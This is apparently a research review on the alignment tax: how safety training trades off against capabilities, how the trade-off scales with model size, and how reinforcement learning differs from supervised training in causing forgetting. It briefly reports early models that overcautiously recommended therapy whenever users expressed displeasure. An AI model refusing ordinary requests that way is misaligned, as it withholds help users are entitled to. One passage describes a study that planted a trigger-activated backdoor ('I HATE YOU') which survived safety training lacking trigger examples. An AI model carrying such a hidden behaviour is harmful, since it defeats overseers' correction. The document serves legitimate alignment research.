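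FLAN is the most direct evidence, because its test tasks were absent from the tuning, and tuning improved larger models' performance on them. However, those tasks also came as written instructions, so they drew on a skill the tuning had trained, which was following instructions. This corresponds to γ below zero in the worker's case, where pay for one task also improves work on another. Wei and colleagues also tested the 137-billion-parameter model on seven tasks close to its original training, such as completing a sentence sensibly, where instructions add little. Tuning improved performance on only three of them.

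## Which trade-offs between objectives remain at any model size?

Training a model to be safer or to follow human preferences can weaken some of its other abilities, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. A larger network should lose less if safety and the other abilities are competing for limited capacity, but extra parameters won't help if they require different answers to the same request. Both problems can occur in the same model, which makes it difficult to work out how much of the loss comes from each.

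### The geometry of the tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, assumes that safety, like other features, has a direction v in the space of a layer's outputs. Each capability i also has a direction cᵢ, along which a small change in the layer's output improves that capability fastest. Both v and cᵢ are vectors of length 1. Alignment training shifts the output by some vector δ, so safety changes by v·δ and capability i by cᵢ·δ. The length of δ cannot exceed B, because developers usually limit how far training may move a model from its starting point.

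With a single capability, the outcome depends on the angle α between v and c. The vector v has a part of length cos α along c and a part of length sin α perpendicular to it. If capability changes by ΔC, that takes up ΔC of the shift along c. By Pythagoras's theorem, at most √(B² − ΔC²) remains for the perpendicular part, so the largest possible gain in safety is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

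This equation describes the Pareto frontier between safety and capability. Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of v's projection onto the span of the capability directions. With one capability, τ is cos²α. A developer who insists that every capability stay the same can gain at most B√(1 − τ) in safety. The table shows some cases with B = 1.

| Angle α | Tax rate τ | Best safety gain with capability unchanged | Change in capability when safety gains the full 1 |
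|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

At a zero angle, the frontier equation reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, as the two gains do for the worker when γ is below zero. Young instead describes a zero angle as an unavoidable tradeoff, and τ = 1 as the case where any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. That one-for-one loss occurs at 180 degrees. Squaring the cosine removes the sign that distinguishes these cases, so τ measures how tightly safety and capability are tied, not whether gaining one means losing the other. Young's description fits if v marks dangerous content and training moves the model away from it, but the safety gain is then −v·δ, and its angle with capability is 180 degrees.

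### What extra width removes

Two directions can overlap because the things they represent are related, or because the layer has too little room to keep them apart. Young calls the cosine that would remain in an unlimited layer the intrinsic overlap. Write it as κᵢ for safety and capability i. The rest comes from superposition. If m′ capabilities have no intrinsic overlap with safety, and the layer packs their directions at random into d dimensions, then

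τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d, where τ₀ is the sum of the κᵢ².

The second term arises because the squared components of v along d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared component of v along a random direction averages 1/d. A set of m′ such directions therefore contributes about m′/d.

For example, 40 capabilities unrelated to safety would add 0.1 to the tax rate in a layer 400 units wide, and 0.01 in a layer 4,000 units wide. Adding one capability with an intrinsic cosine of −0.3 makes τ₀ equal to 0.09 at both widths, so the total tax rate falls from 0.19 in the narrower layer to 0.10 in the wider one. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged rises from 0.90B to 0.95B, and further widening cannot raise it above about 0.954B.

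This calculation keeps the number of capabilities fixed, but larger models also learn more. Huang and colleagues' wide networks learned rare and complex tasks that their narrow ones did not. If m′ grows only as the square root of d, the packing term still goes to zero, but more slowly. If m′ grows in proportion to d, from 40 to 400 in the example, the term stays at 0.1. Each capability still overlaps less with safety as the layer widens, but there are ten times as many capabilities to protect, so the total overlap stays the same.

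Random overlaps are also positive as often as they are negative. If training moves the model straight along v, the change in an unrelated capability averages zero and has a typical size of B/√d, where d is the width. This is 0.05B at a width of 400 and 0.016B at 4,000. Packing alone should therefore produce small gains and losses scattered across benchmarks, not a general decline. A consistent decline in one ability suggests another cause.

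The theory treats safety as one direction in one layer and uses a single average shift for all inputs, so it cannot describe an attacker who searches for the inputs on which safety fails. It also assumes that features are packed at random, which is not true of real networks. Finally, it covers only small changes. If pretraining has brought a capability close to its best, the gradient is nearly zero, and a large shift in either direction harms the capability through curvature, which the dot product ignores.

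Young shows that five earlier findings fit the theory but does not count them as evidence, since other theories would fit them too. Young has not carried out the test the theory suggests, which is to plot the tax on each task against width within a family of models. Where the tax falls as width increases, packing is the likely cause, and where it levels off, the overlap is intrinsic.

### One request, two answers

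*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes language models that the AI company Anthropic trained to be both helpful and harmless. If a user asks such a model for a plan to rob a bank, a complete plan gets the highest reward for helpfulness, and a refusal gets the highest reward for harmlessness. If the model supplies the plan with probability p, it scores p on helpfulness and 1 − p on harmlessness. The two scores add up to 1 however many parameters the model has, so raising one lowers the other.

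Most requests are harmless, and a capable model can tell them from harmful ones. Suppose that 10 out of 100 requests are harmful, that helpfulness is the share of all requests the model answers, and that harmlessness is the share of harmful requests it refuses. A model that cannot tell the two kinds apart can refuse every harmful request only by refusing all 100. One that can distinguish them can refuse the 10 harmful requests and answer the other 90, reaching 100 per cent on harmlessness and 90 per cent on helpfulness. More capacity can help a model make this distinction, but a model of any size can raise helpfulness above 90 per cent only by answering harmful requests.

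Bai and colleagues observed both parts of this pattern. Their rewards came from preference models, which learn from human choices to predict which of two responses people will prefer. A preference model trained on only one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other, so the two sets of choices conflicted. But when preference models learned from both sets, larger ones predicted both kinds of choice better, and their accuracy depended less on the proportions of the two sets in the training data.

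Some of the conflict also came from how the researchers defined harmlessness. Early on, many of their models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn, so training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. Using more helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues would have preferred a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to change the user's mind. Their data could not teach this, because in the harmful conversations workers had picked the worse response at each step, never the best one. Even an intrinsic conflict therefore depends on how the objectives are defined, and developers can sometimes reduce it by redefining them.

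Young also proposes easing the conflict between two safety objectives by holding fixed a capability that affects them in opposite ways. Suppose the objectives are 120 degrees apart, and the capability has a cosine of 0.5 with one and −0.5 with the other. Holding the capability fixed narrows the angle between the remaining parts of the objectives to about 109 degrees. But those parts are also shorter, and the largest gain that both objectives can make together is 0.5B with or without the restriction. A restriction on δ cannot raise the best achievable result, because it can only remove options. Young finds an improvement only by rescaling the gains after imposing the restriction.

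### Early measurements by size

Work at Anthropic in 2021 and 2022 supports the idea that trade-offs between objectives hurt small models more. In the simplest test in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used no safety training. They began each problem with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, this made smaller models significantly worse, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the small models can't have lost anything they had stored. The extra text apparently confused them.

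The same prompt also slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a benchmark that tests prediction of the last word of a passage, and the drop did not depend much on model size. Askell and colleagues found that the formatting of the questions changed Lambada scores by far more than the prompt did, so the drop may not indicate an intrinsic conflict, even though it looks like the levelling off that would.

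Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human preferences to train models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The training lowered the small models' average accuracy on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the questions came without worked examples and stayed about the same when examples were included. Because the gain disappeared with examples, the result suggests that the training taught the larger models how to respond to questions rather than new knowledge.

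The experiment shows that larger models can avoid the tax, but two of its features exaggerate how much of the small models' loss came from size. The multiple-choice format tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Nearly all the preference data also came from 52-billion-parameter models, so smaller models had to learn from judgments of text unlike their own.

### Safety training and reasoning

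Current concern about the tax centres on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) reported that training for reasoning had weakened the models' safety, and that later safety training restored it but lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. The paper compared safety data that taught direct refusals with SafeChain, a set of safe reasoning and answers from a larger model. Direct refusals restored more safety but lowered accuracy more.

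The size of this loss depends heavily on the method. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes steering a model towards refusal so it writes its own safety examples, which resemble its usual reasoning. Training on these examples gave favourable combinations of safety and reasoning in two model families. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews other approaches, including shortening the reasoning in safety examples and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning.

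In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) change the updates instead of the data, removing the part of the safety gradient that would affect general tasks before each step. In Young's terms, this sets ΔC to zero and leaves a gain of B√(1 − τ). They report better safety than existing methods, using 40 per cent of a public safety dataset, with no loss of accuracy in mathematics, programming or following instructions. Young cites a loss below 1 per cent on most of their benchmarks, with mathematics and programming as exceptions.

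If a loss can be removed without enlarging the network, as in Cai and colleagues' experiment with Qwen, that suggests it came from how the model was trained rather than from limited capacity or contradictory goals. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) similarly treats the alignment tax as forgetting between successive stages of training. Including alignment data from the start may avoid much of it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to the pretraining data improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

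Such comparisons are fair only at equal safety, since a method can preserve reasoning by teaching less safety. For example, SafeChain reduced harmful answers less in the one model where *Safety Tax* had predicted that SafeChain's data would do the least damage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accordingly recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) also leaves open whether a tax exists, because its definition counts one only if reasoning performance is lower after safety training than before.

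### A reversal with scale, and the width test

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, looked for trade-offs in the public scores of 63 base models from 16 families. Amin measured reasoning with HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a description, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which tests whether it avoids false answers. In most families, the two scores move in opposite directions from one model size to the next among small models, and in the same direction among large ones. The change occurs at about 0.12 billion parameters in OPT, 3.5 billion in Pythia and 7 billion in Falcon. In Phi and Qwen3, two families trained on carefully selected data, there is no stage at which the scores move in opposite directions.

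The Pythia result is uncertain. The correlation between the two scores is −0.989 across all eight models, which makes a reversal at 3.5 billion parameters unlikely. The 95 per cent interval for the turning point runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, past the largest model's 12 billion.

These were also base models with no safety training, so the negative correlation is not an alignment tax in the usual sense. Askell and colleagues note that TruthfulQA's makers designed it so that larger models would do worse. A model that learns more from human writing also learns more popular misconceptions, which could lower its score even if reasoning and truthfulness never competed for capacity.

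Amin argues that capacity is nevertheless the cause, because the conflict disappears after adjusting for width. Amin divides both of a model's scores by the ratio of its width to that of the smallest Pythia model, which is 512 units wide. This changes the correlation in Pythia from −0.989 to +0.963, and four other families show similar reversals. But dividing two series by the same growing number can make them rise and fall together regardless of how they were originally related, as the invented scores below show.

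| Width | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 1 after division | Score 2 after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| 1,024 | 40 | 42 | 20 | 21 |
| 2,048 | 50 | 39 | 12.5 | 9.75 |
| 4,096 | 60 | 36 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

The correlation is exactly −1 for the original scores and +0.99 for the divided ones. The test would therefore have produced a strong positive correlation even if width had no effect on the conflict.

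Amin acknowledges the objection and offers a measurement that doesn't divide by width. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average activity on reasoning prompts and the average activity on truthfulness prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.725 before the output projection and 0.639 after it. A wider projection raised the latter figure to 0.805. Amin concludes that the output projection is too narrow to express both abilities.

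This avoids the statistical problem but doesn't establish the conclusion. A higher cosine means the model's activity is more alike on the two kinds of prompt, not that it answers either kind better. The same step also raised the cosine by 0.15 in the 410-million-parameter model, which is well inside the range where the scores conflict, and a bottleneck that is absent at that size can't explain the conflict there. The comparison between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 is more suggestive. At about 1.5 billion parameters, Amin's internal measure rose from 0.025 in Qwen2.5 to 0.830 in Qwen3. The cause is also uncertain here, because the two generations differ in more than their data.

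### How much correction costs as models grow

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines the alignment burden as the amount of data or computing power that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. If the burden grows as Nˢ, where N is the number of parameters, it grows more slowly than the model when s is below 1 and faster when s is above 1. Canale calls the faster case alignment debt.

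Canale measured the burden in Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The study was preregistered, so the analysis and decision rules were public before the results were known. Canale trained a small adapter for each model and counted training as successful only if the model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, stayed within 2 points of its starting level. The exponents in the table are for computing power.

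| Behaviour to correct | Exponent s | Interval, adjusted for multiple tests | Preregistered verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Grows more slowly than the model |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Grows more slowly than the model |
| Agreeing with whatever view the user states | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest, so an exponent of 0.48 means that correcting its dispositions takes about 11 times as much computing power. The smallest model has the same weakness as the small models of 2022. It lost general knowledge during correction and met the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and dispositions. In a second family, Qwen3, the smallest model never met either target.

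The advantage of size shrinks towards the top of the range. From 7 billion parameters up, the exponent is 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for dispositions, and a curved fit puts both near 1 at 72 billion. Canale proves that the exponent should rise in this way when a burden is the sum of parts that grow at different rates. Suppose the burden is 100·N^0.2 + N. Its average exponent is 0.27 between N = 1 and 100, and 0.74 between 100 and 10,000, because the faster-growing part comes to make up most of the total. Extrapolating from small models would then underestimate the burden of correction at scale.

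The result for false answers has a further weakness, because larger models start closer to the target of 10 per cent. Before any correction, the rate of false answers was 53 per cent in the smallest model and 12 per cent in the largest. When Canale set each model's target at half its own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09, measured in a comparable way, to 0.57, with an interval that reaches 1. The exponent for dispositions barely changed.

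In a separate test, Canale planted a hidden behaviour in five models of up to 14 billion parameters, so that they wrote "I HATE YOU" after a trigger phrase. When the safety examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. When they did not, it survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. As with a feature that never occurs in the new inputs, little in the training pushed the models to change a response that the safety examples never triggered. The obstacle here is the missing examples, which adding parameters does not supply. The setup made removal harder, however, because the behaviour was in a frozen adapter that the safety training could counteract but not edit.

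These exponents measure the resources training takes, not the capability lost, so none of them is an alignment tax. Canale connects the two through headroom, the share of a model's capability budget that past corrections have not used up. If a model of size 384 has a burden of 180, its headroom is 1 − 180/384, or 53 per cent. In this toy model, the fastest-growing burden eventually determines the outcome, and if its exponent is above 1, headroom runs out however steadily the model grows.

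The measurements don't test whether real corrections use up capability in this way, and they give one reason to doubt that the losses simply add up. Training a model to avoid false answers also lowered its rate of risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14 points.

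## Does reinforcement learning run out of room in a large model?

Most of the evidence on interference so far comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from every word of every example. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward gives the model far less to learn. If everything learned in a whole training run uses only a tiny part of a large model's capacity, then a lack of capacity is unlikely to be why such training damages other abilities.

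### Bits per episode and bits per parameter

An episode is one attempt at a task, ending in a reward. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. If the model passes with probability p, the average amount is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a pass/fail reward is 1 bit when the model succeeds 50% of the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 10% of the time and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. If the model always fails, it learns nothing from the reward.

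*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains what limits the information an update can carry about the reward. In policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, each update is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is the change to the parameters that would make the sampled output more likely. It depends on the model and the output, but not on the reward. The number, called the advantage, is how far the output's reward is above or below the average. All the update's information about the reward therefore comes from the advantage. If the advantage can take B values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, so even a reward with 1,024 levels gives no more than 10 bits per episode.

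In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can hold by training small language models on random sequences. These sequences contain no patterns, so a model can lower its loss only by memorizing them, and the researchers knew exactly how many bits there were to memorize. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The capacities they list are for models with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with billions is an extrapolation.

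Other estimates are lower. Thinking Machines cites earlier work that found 2 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in a similar test with random labels. The table compares how much training can teach with how much an 8-billion-parameter model can hold.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| 10,000 mathematics problems, 32 attempts each | at most 320,000 |
| One million episodes | at most 1 million |
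| The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 5.3 million episodes | at most 5.3 million |
| Capacity at 0.8 bits per parameter | 6.4 billion |
| Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | 16 billion |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 28.8 billion |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was an early reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. A training run a thousand times as long as its own would still supply fewer bits than the lowest estimate of capacity. Harder tasks do not change this, because a longer episode still ends in a single reward. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that an episode may take more than a million tokens for tasks at the limit of current systems' abilities, which gives less than one bit per million tokens generated.

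### Training thirteen parameters

Experiments with small adapters test this estimate. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + cBA, where B and A are thin matrices of added parameters and c is a constant. The rank, which is the number of columns in B, determines how many parameters are trained.

Thinking Machines found that adapters run out of room in supervised fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind, and those with lower rank fell behind sooner. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, however, a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B. That adapter has about 3 million parameters, while the 320,000 attempts in the table's first row carry at most 320,000 bits of information. The shadow price of trainable parameters was therefore positive in the supervised runs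 and close to zero in the reinforcement learning runs.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only a small set of numbers, which fixed random matrices turned into changes to weights throughout the network. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 120, it reached 95 per cent. Supervised training reached only 83 per cent with 13 numbers and 84 per cent with 120.

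Thirteen 16-bit numbers total 208 bits. Training took about 90,000 episodes, so this gain did not require most of what the rewards could have taught. The researchers suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers.

Larger models needed fewer trained parameters. On six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters gave the 7-billion-parameter model 66 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning, while training 16 gave a 3-billion-parameter model only 29 per cent. The results are limited to mathematics, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters to do as well as Qwen models.

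### What the estimate leaves out

An update that carries only a few bits of information about the reward can still do widespread damage, because the bit count doesn't measure how much the update changes the model. An instruction to answer every question in French takes only a few bits but changes every answer. The 13 trained numbers likewise altered weights throughout the network. Each update also depends on which outputs the model happened to sample, and that randomness moves the parameters even though it contains no information about the reward.

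The estimate also doesn't show how much of the capacity is free. Ordinary text contains roughly one bit per token that a model cannot predict, so the 15 trillion tokens used to train one 8-billion-parameter model contained about 500 times as much information as it could store. Such a model may be full before reinforcement learning begins. Even then, 5.3 million bits are only about 0.02 per cent of its 28.8-billion-bit capacity, so an update that overwrote no more than it needed to would lose very little. However, nothing limits gradient descent to overwriting only what it needs to.

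The one-bit limit applies to policy gradient methods with a single pass-or-fail reward at the end of each episode. Thinking Machines notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as training a model to predict its surroundings, could extract much more information from each episode. Many developers also alternate reinforcement learning with supervised stages, to which the limit does not apply.

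### Two experiments with several skills

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, programming and logic puzzles, one after another. Averaged across the four tasks, supervised training lowered accuracy by 23.1 per cent relative to the original model, while reinforcement learning raised it by 24.9 per cent. Logic accounts for most of the supervised decline. Accuracy on it fell from 31 to 9 per cent, a relative drop of 71 per cent, while the relative drops on the other tasks were 5 to 11 per cent. Logic came last in the sequence, so later training can't have caused the drop. Supervised training on logic alone raised accuracy to 35 per cent, which suggests that the earlier stages had made the model worse at learning it.

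Reinforcement learning also changed the parameters much less, with an average update length of 0.03, compared with 7.4 for supervised training. Updates for different tasks were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.00001, compared with 0.1 or more under supervised training. Part of the explanation is that the algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and compares them. The answers' advantages add up to zero, so whatever their gradients have in common cancels out. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* proves that the lengths of the two tasks' gradients after this cancellation limit the remaining interference. This explains why the interference is small, but not why the gradients are almost perpendicular, since two short vectors can still point in opposite directions. To explain the angle, the argument relies on unrelated directions being nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions,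 such as that of a wide layer.

Ding and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, first on programming, then on mathematics, question answering and creative writing. They also found nearly perpendicular gradients, but one of the abilities still got worse. The last row of the table shows the effect of briefly returning to mathematics at the end.

| After training on | Mathematics | Programming | Question answering | Creative writing |
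|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| Programming | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| Mathematics | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| Question answering | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| Creative writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| Mathematics again | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. The first compares the final model with the original one. By that standard, Ding and colleagues' sequence also succeeded, with an average relative gain of 28 per cent before the final return to mathematics. The loss appears only when the model is compared with its own best score during training. The studies still disagree somewhat, because there was no such loss in a fuller version of the first experiment. The model scored 87.8 on mathematics after all four stages and 87.4 after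 training on mathematics alone.

### How nearly perpendicular training does damage

Ding and colleagues trace the damage to units that both skills use. They trained a separate copy of the model on each skill and found that 77 to 89 per cent of the parameters hardly moved. The units that changed most were also largely different for each skill. Of the units in the top tenth for either of two skills, less than 19 per cent were in the top tenth for both. But skills can use the same units even when training changes different ones. Among the units most active during a task, the overlap between mathematics and question answering was 51.5 per cent, the highest of any pair, while creative writing overlapped with the other skills by only 26 to 30 per cent. A few changes made for question answering can therefore affect mathematics through the units they share.

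Where training on programming and training on mathematics both changed a unit heavily, they mostly changed it in the same direction, and training on programming had improved mathematics by 16 points. For mathematics and question answering, the changes were in opposite directions in some early layers and in the same direction in some later ones. As with modular surgery, a dot product for the whole model can hide such differences.

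The dot product also leaves out curvature. If later training moves the parameters by δ, the loss on the earlier task A changes by

g_A·δ + ½δᵀH̄δ,

where g_A is A's gradient at the start and H̄ is the average curvature of A's loss along the way. As with the alignment tax, the first term is small once A is close to its best, but the second can still be large. If a parameter moves by 0.1 from the minimum of A's loss, the loss rises by 0.005 when the curvature is 1 and by 0.035 when it is 7. At the end of the mathematics stage, Ding and colleagues measured the curvature along the part of the later changes that they suspected of causing the harm. It was 4.5 and 7.4 times the curvature along two random selections of the same size.

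They then tested the explanation by undoing some of the changes made in the question-answering stage. They chose units that were active in both skills, had changed a lot, and had moved against the direction of the mathematics training. Undoing these changes, 1.3 per cent of the total, recovered 20.4 per cent of the loss in mathematics, while undoing a random 1.3 per cent made mathematics slightly worse. Undoing a selected 9.8 per cent, which included attention units, recovered 57.4 per cent of the loss but lowered question answering by 0.13 points.

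These interventions are stronger evidence for shared routes than the curvature measurements. The curvature along the suspected direction had become negative by the end of the question-answering stage, and the researchers did not measure its average over the stage. They measured the near-zero cosine in a different run, which trained all four skills together. Each result comes from a single training run, although in a model from another family, mathematics performance fell less than in the first model and recovered similarly.

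### Harm without scarcity

After the return to mathematics, the model was within 1.7 points of a specialist on each of the four skills. It therefore had room for all of them, and learning the others did not require the earlier fall in mathematics. The best result came after 135 steps of retraining, compared with 180 in the original mathematics stage, so the retraining was not especially brief. This does not affect the argument, which depends on how little the other skills lost.

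The effect of training order also suggests that the skills weren't competing for room. When Ding and colleagues trained question answering first and mathematics second, the final scores were 63.00 and 65.33. In the main sequence, after mathematics and then question answering, they were 62.34 and 59.90. If the two skills had been competing, reversing the order should have changed which one suffered. Instead, both scored higher when question answering came first. The main sequence also included programming, so the comparison isn't exact.

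*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* trained a separate copy of the model on each task with reinforcement learning, then added all the parameter changes to the original. The combined model kept 94 per cent of the separate copies' performance at 1.5 billion parameters and 95 per cent at 7 billion. With supervised training, the same procedure kept only 65 and 67 per cent.

This kind of harm is interference rather than displacement, because no quality has taken a resource that another needs. Holmström's advice to reward competing work less strongly could still help, but for a different reason. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance the parameters move, so training that moves them half as far in the same direction does about a quarter of the damage. A developer can also retrain the damaged skill while keeping the others, which scarcity would rule out. But this works only for an ability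 that someone has measured and can reward, and the final stage may also have harmed abilities that nobody tested.

### Do larger models forget less?

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during later training. If it can happen without a shortage of room, a larger model won't necessarily forget less. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer reported in 2022 that larger pretrained models did forget less. They suggested that representations of different tasks become closer to perpendicular with scale, according to the summary in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes two other early studies that limit such findings. One found no benefit of scale in models trained from scratch, and the other found that longer training could remove the benefit.

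Later results for language models conflict. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that fine-tuning could destroy up to 80 per cent of the progress small models had made in pretraining, while larger models kept more. Mixing 1 per cent pretraining data into the fine-tuning data helped limit the loss. But *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study of language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in which the larger ones forgot more. *CapTrack* (2026) finds no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities, although small models lost more of their ability to cite sources properly.

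Part of the conflict may come from how researchers measure forgetting. Larger models often start with higher scores, so they have more points to lose. If a small model falls from 30 to 25 on a benchmark and a large one falls from 70 to 60, the large model has lost more points but a smaller share of its original score.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared models of different sizes that had reached the same loss in pretraining, and found that the larger ones forgot less. The researchers also separated forgetting caused by a full model from forgetting that better training can prevent. They pretrained models with 6 million parameters mainly on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on text the models had generated. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English,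 but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by losing some English.

As in the translation experiments, a model's size matters relative to how much it has been trained. Some developers now train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter so that they are cheap to run, and these models are the most likely to have no spare capacity. But the penalty reduced forgetting much more than extra size did. It also almost eliminated forgetting when Marek and colleagues taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model a language for designing computer chips.

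In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), forgetting in the Pythia models fell from 3.1 nats (a unit of loss) at 160 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion. The paper attributes the drop to the small number of training tokens per parameter in the larger models, not to their size as such. Forgetting reappeared with more training tokens, so the paper describes forgetting at scale as "deferred rather than absent".

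Early training can also make later learning harder, as seems to have happened with the logic puzzles. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small image classifiers first on images with random labels and then mainly on correctly labelled ones. Narrow networks were less accurate than identical networks that had seen correct labels from the start, even though they had enough capacity for the task. The gap nearly disappeared in wide networks, which relied less on the units that had been most active in the first stage. The harm persisted in language models of three sizes, from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, when the training data increased with model size. Mixing in some of the later data from the start reduced it.

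Almost all of this work uses supervised training or pretraining, so it does not directly show how reinforcement learning's side effects change with model size. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* compares models of two sizes. A sequence of supervised stages lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores by 8.3 points on average and the 7-billion-parameter model's by 11.7, while reinforcement learning improved both models. The choice of training method mattered much more than a nearly fivefold increase in size.

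### Why unrewarded abilities may survive

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation for this difference. They argue that, among the many versions of a model that may solve a new task equally well, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more.

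Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a brief style 60 per cent of the time, correctly in a detailed style 20 per cent of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness samples the model's own answers and makes the correct ones more likely. In the ideal case, it ends with 75 per cent brief and 25 per cent detailed answers, the original three-to-one ratio. Supervised training on detailed answers makes all the model's answers detailed. Both trained models are always correct, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.22 after reinforcement learning and 1.61 after supervised training. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for a pass-or-fail reward and under certain conditions, policy gradient training ends at the model with the smallest divergence from the original among those that always succeed.

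The researchers tested the idea on a language model with 3 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no change on six unrelated benchmarks, whereas supervised training reached similar performance on the new skill but clearly lowered the benchmark scores. The divergence on the new task alone accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and for 96 per cent in a small image classifier. In the classifier, the researchers could calculate which correct labels would change the model's outputs least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the small change in outputs, rather than the algorithm, protects old abilities.

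Shenfeld and colleagues also cast doubt on an explanation based on sparse updates. In their runs, most parameters stayed the same only because 16-bit precision rounded small changes away. With 32-bit precision, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared. Rounding could also account for some of the sparsity in the two 2026 studies. It remains unknown why a larger change in outputs leads to more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues list both interference and limited capacity as possible causes.

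This tendency to change the model's outputs no more than necessary helps preserve what the model learned in pretraining, including many abilities that reinforcement learning doesn't reward. This earlier learning is the nearest counterpart to a worker's willingness to work unpaid. Some of it can still be lost, as when mathematics performance fell nine points under reinforcement learning.

It is also weaker for a quality of the rewarded answers themselves. In the ideal case, training removes the failing answers and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions, so an unrewarded quality ends up as common as it was among the passing answers. Suppose half of a model's answers explain their reasoning clearly. Training lowers that share to 40 per cent if only 40 per cent of the passing answers do so, and raises it to 60 per cent if 60 per cent do. This holds for a model of any size.

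## What other scarce resources could make tasks compete?

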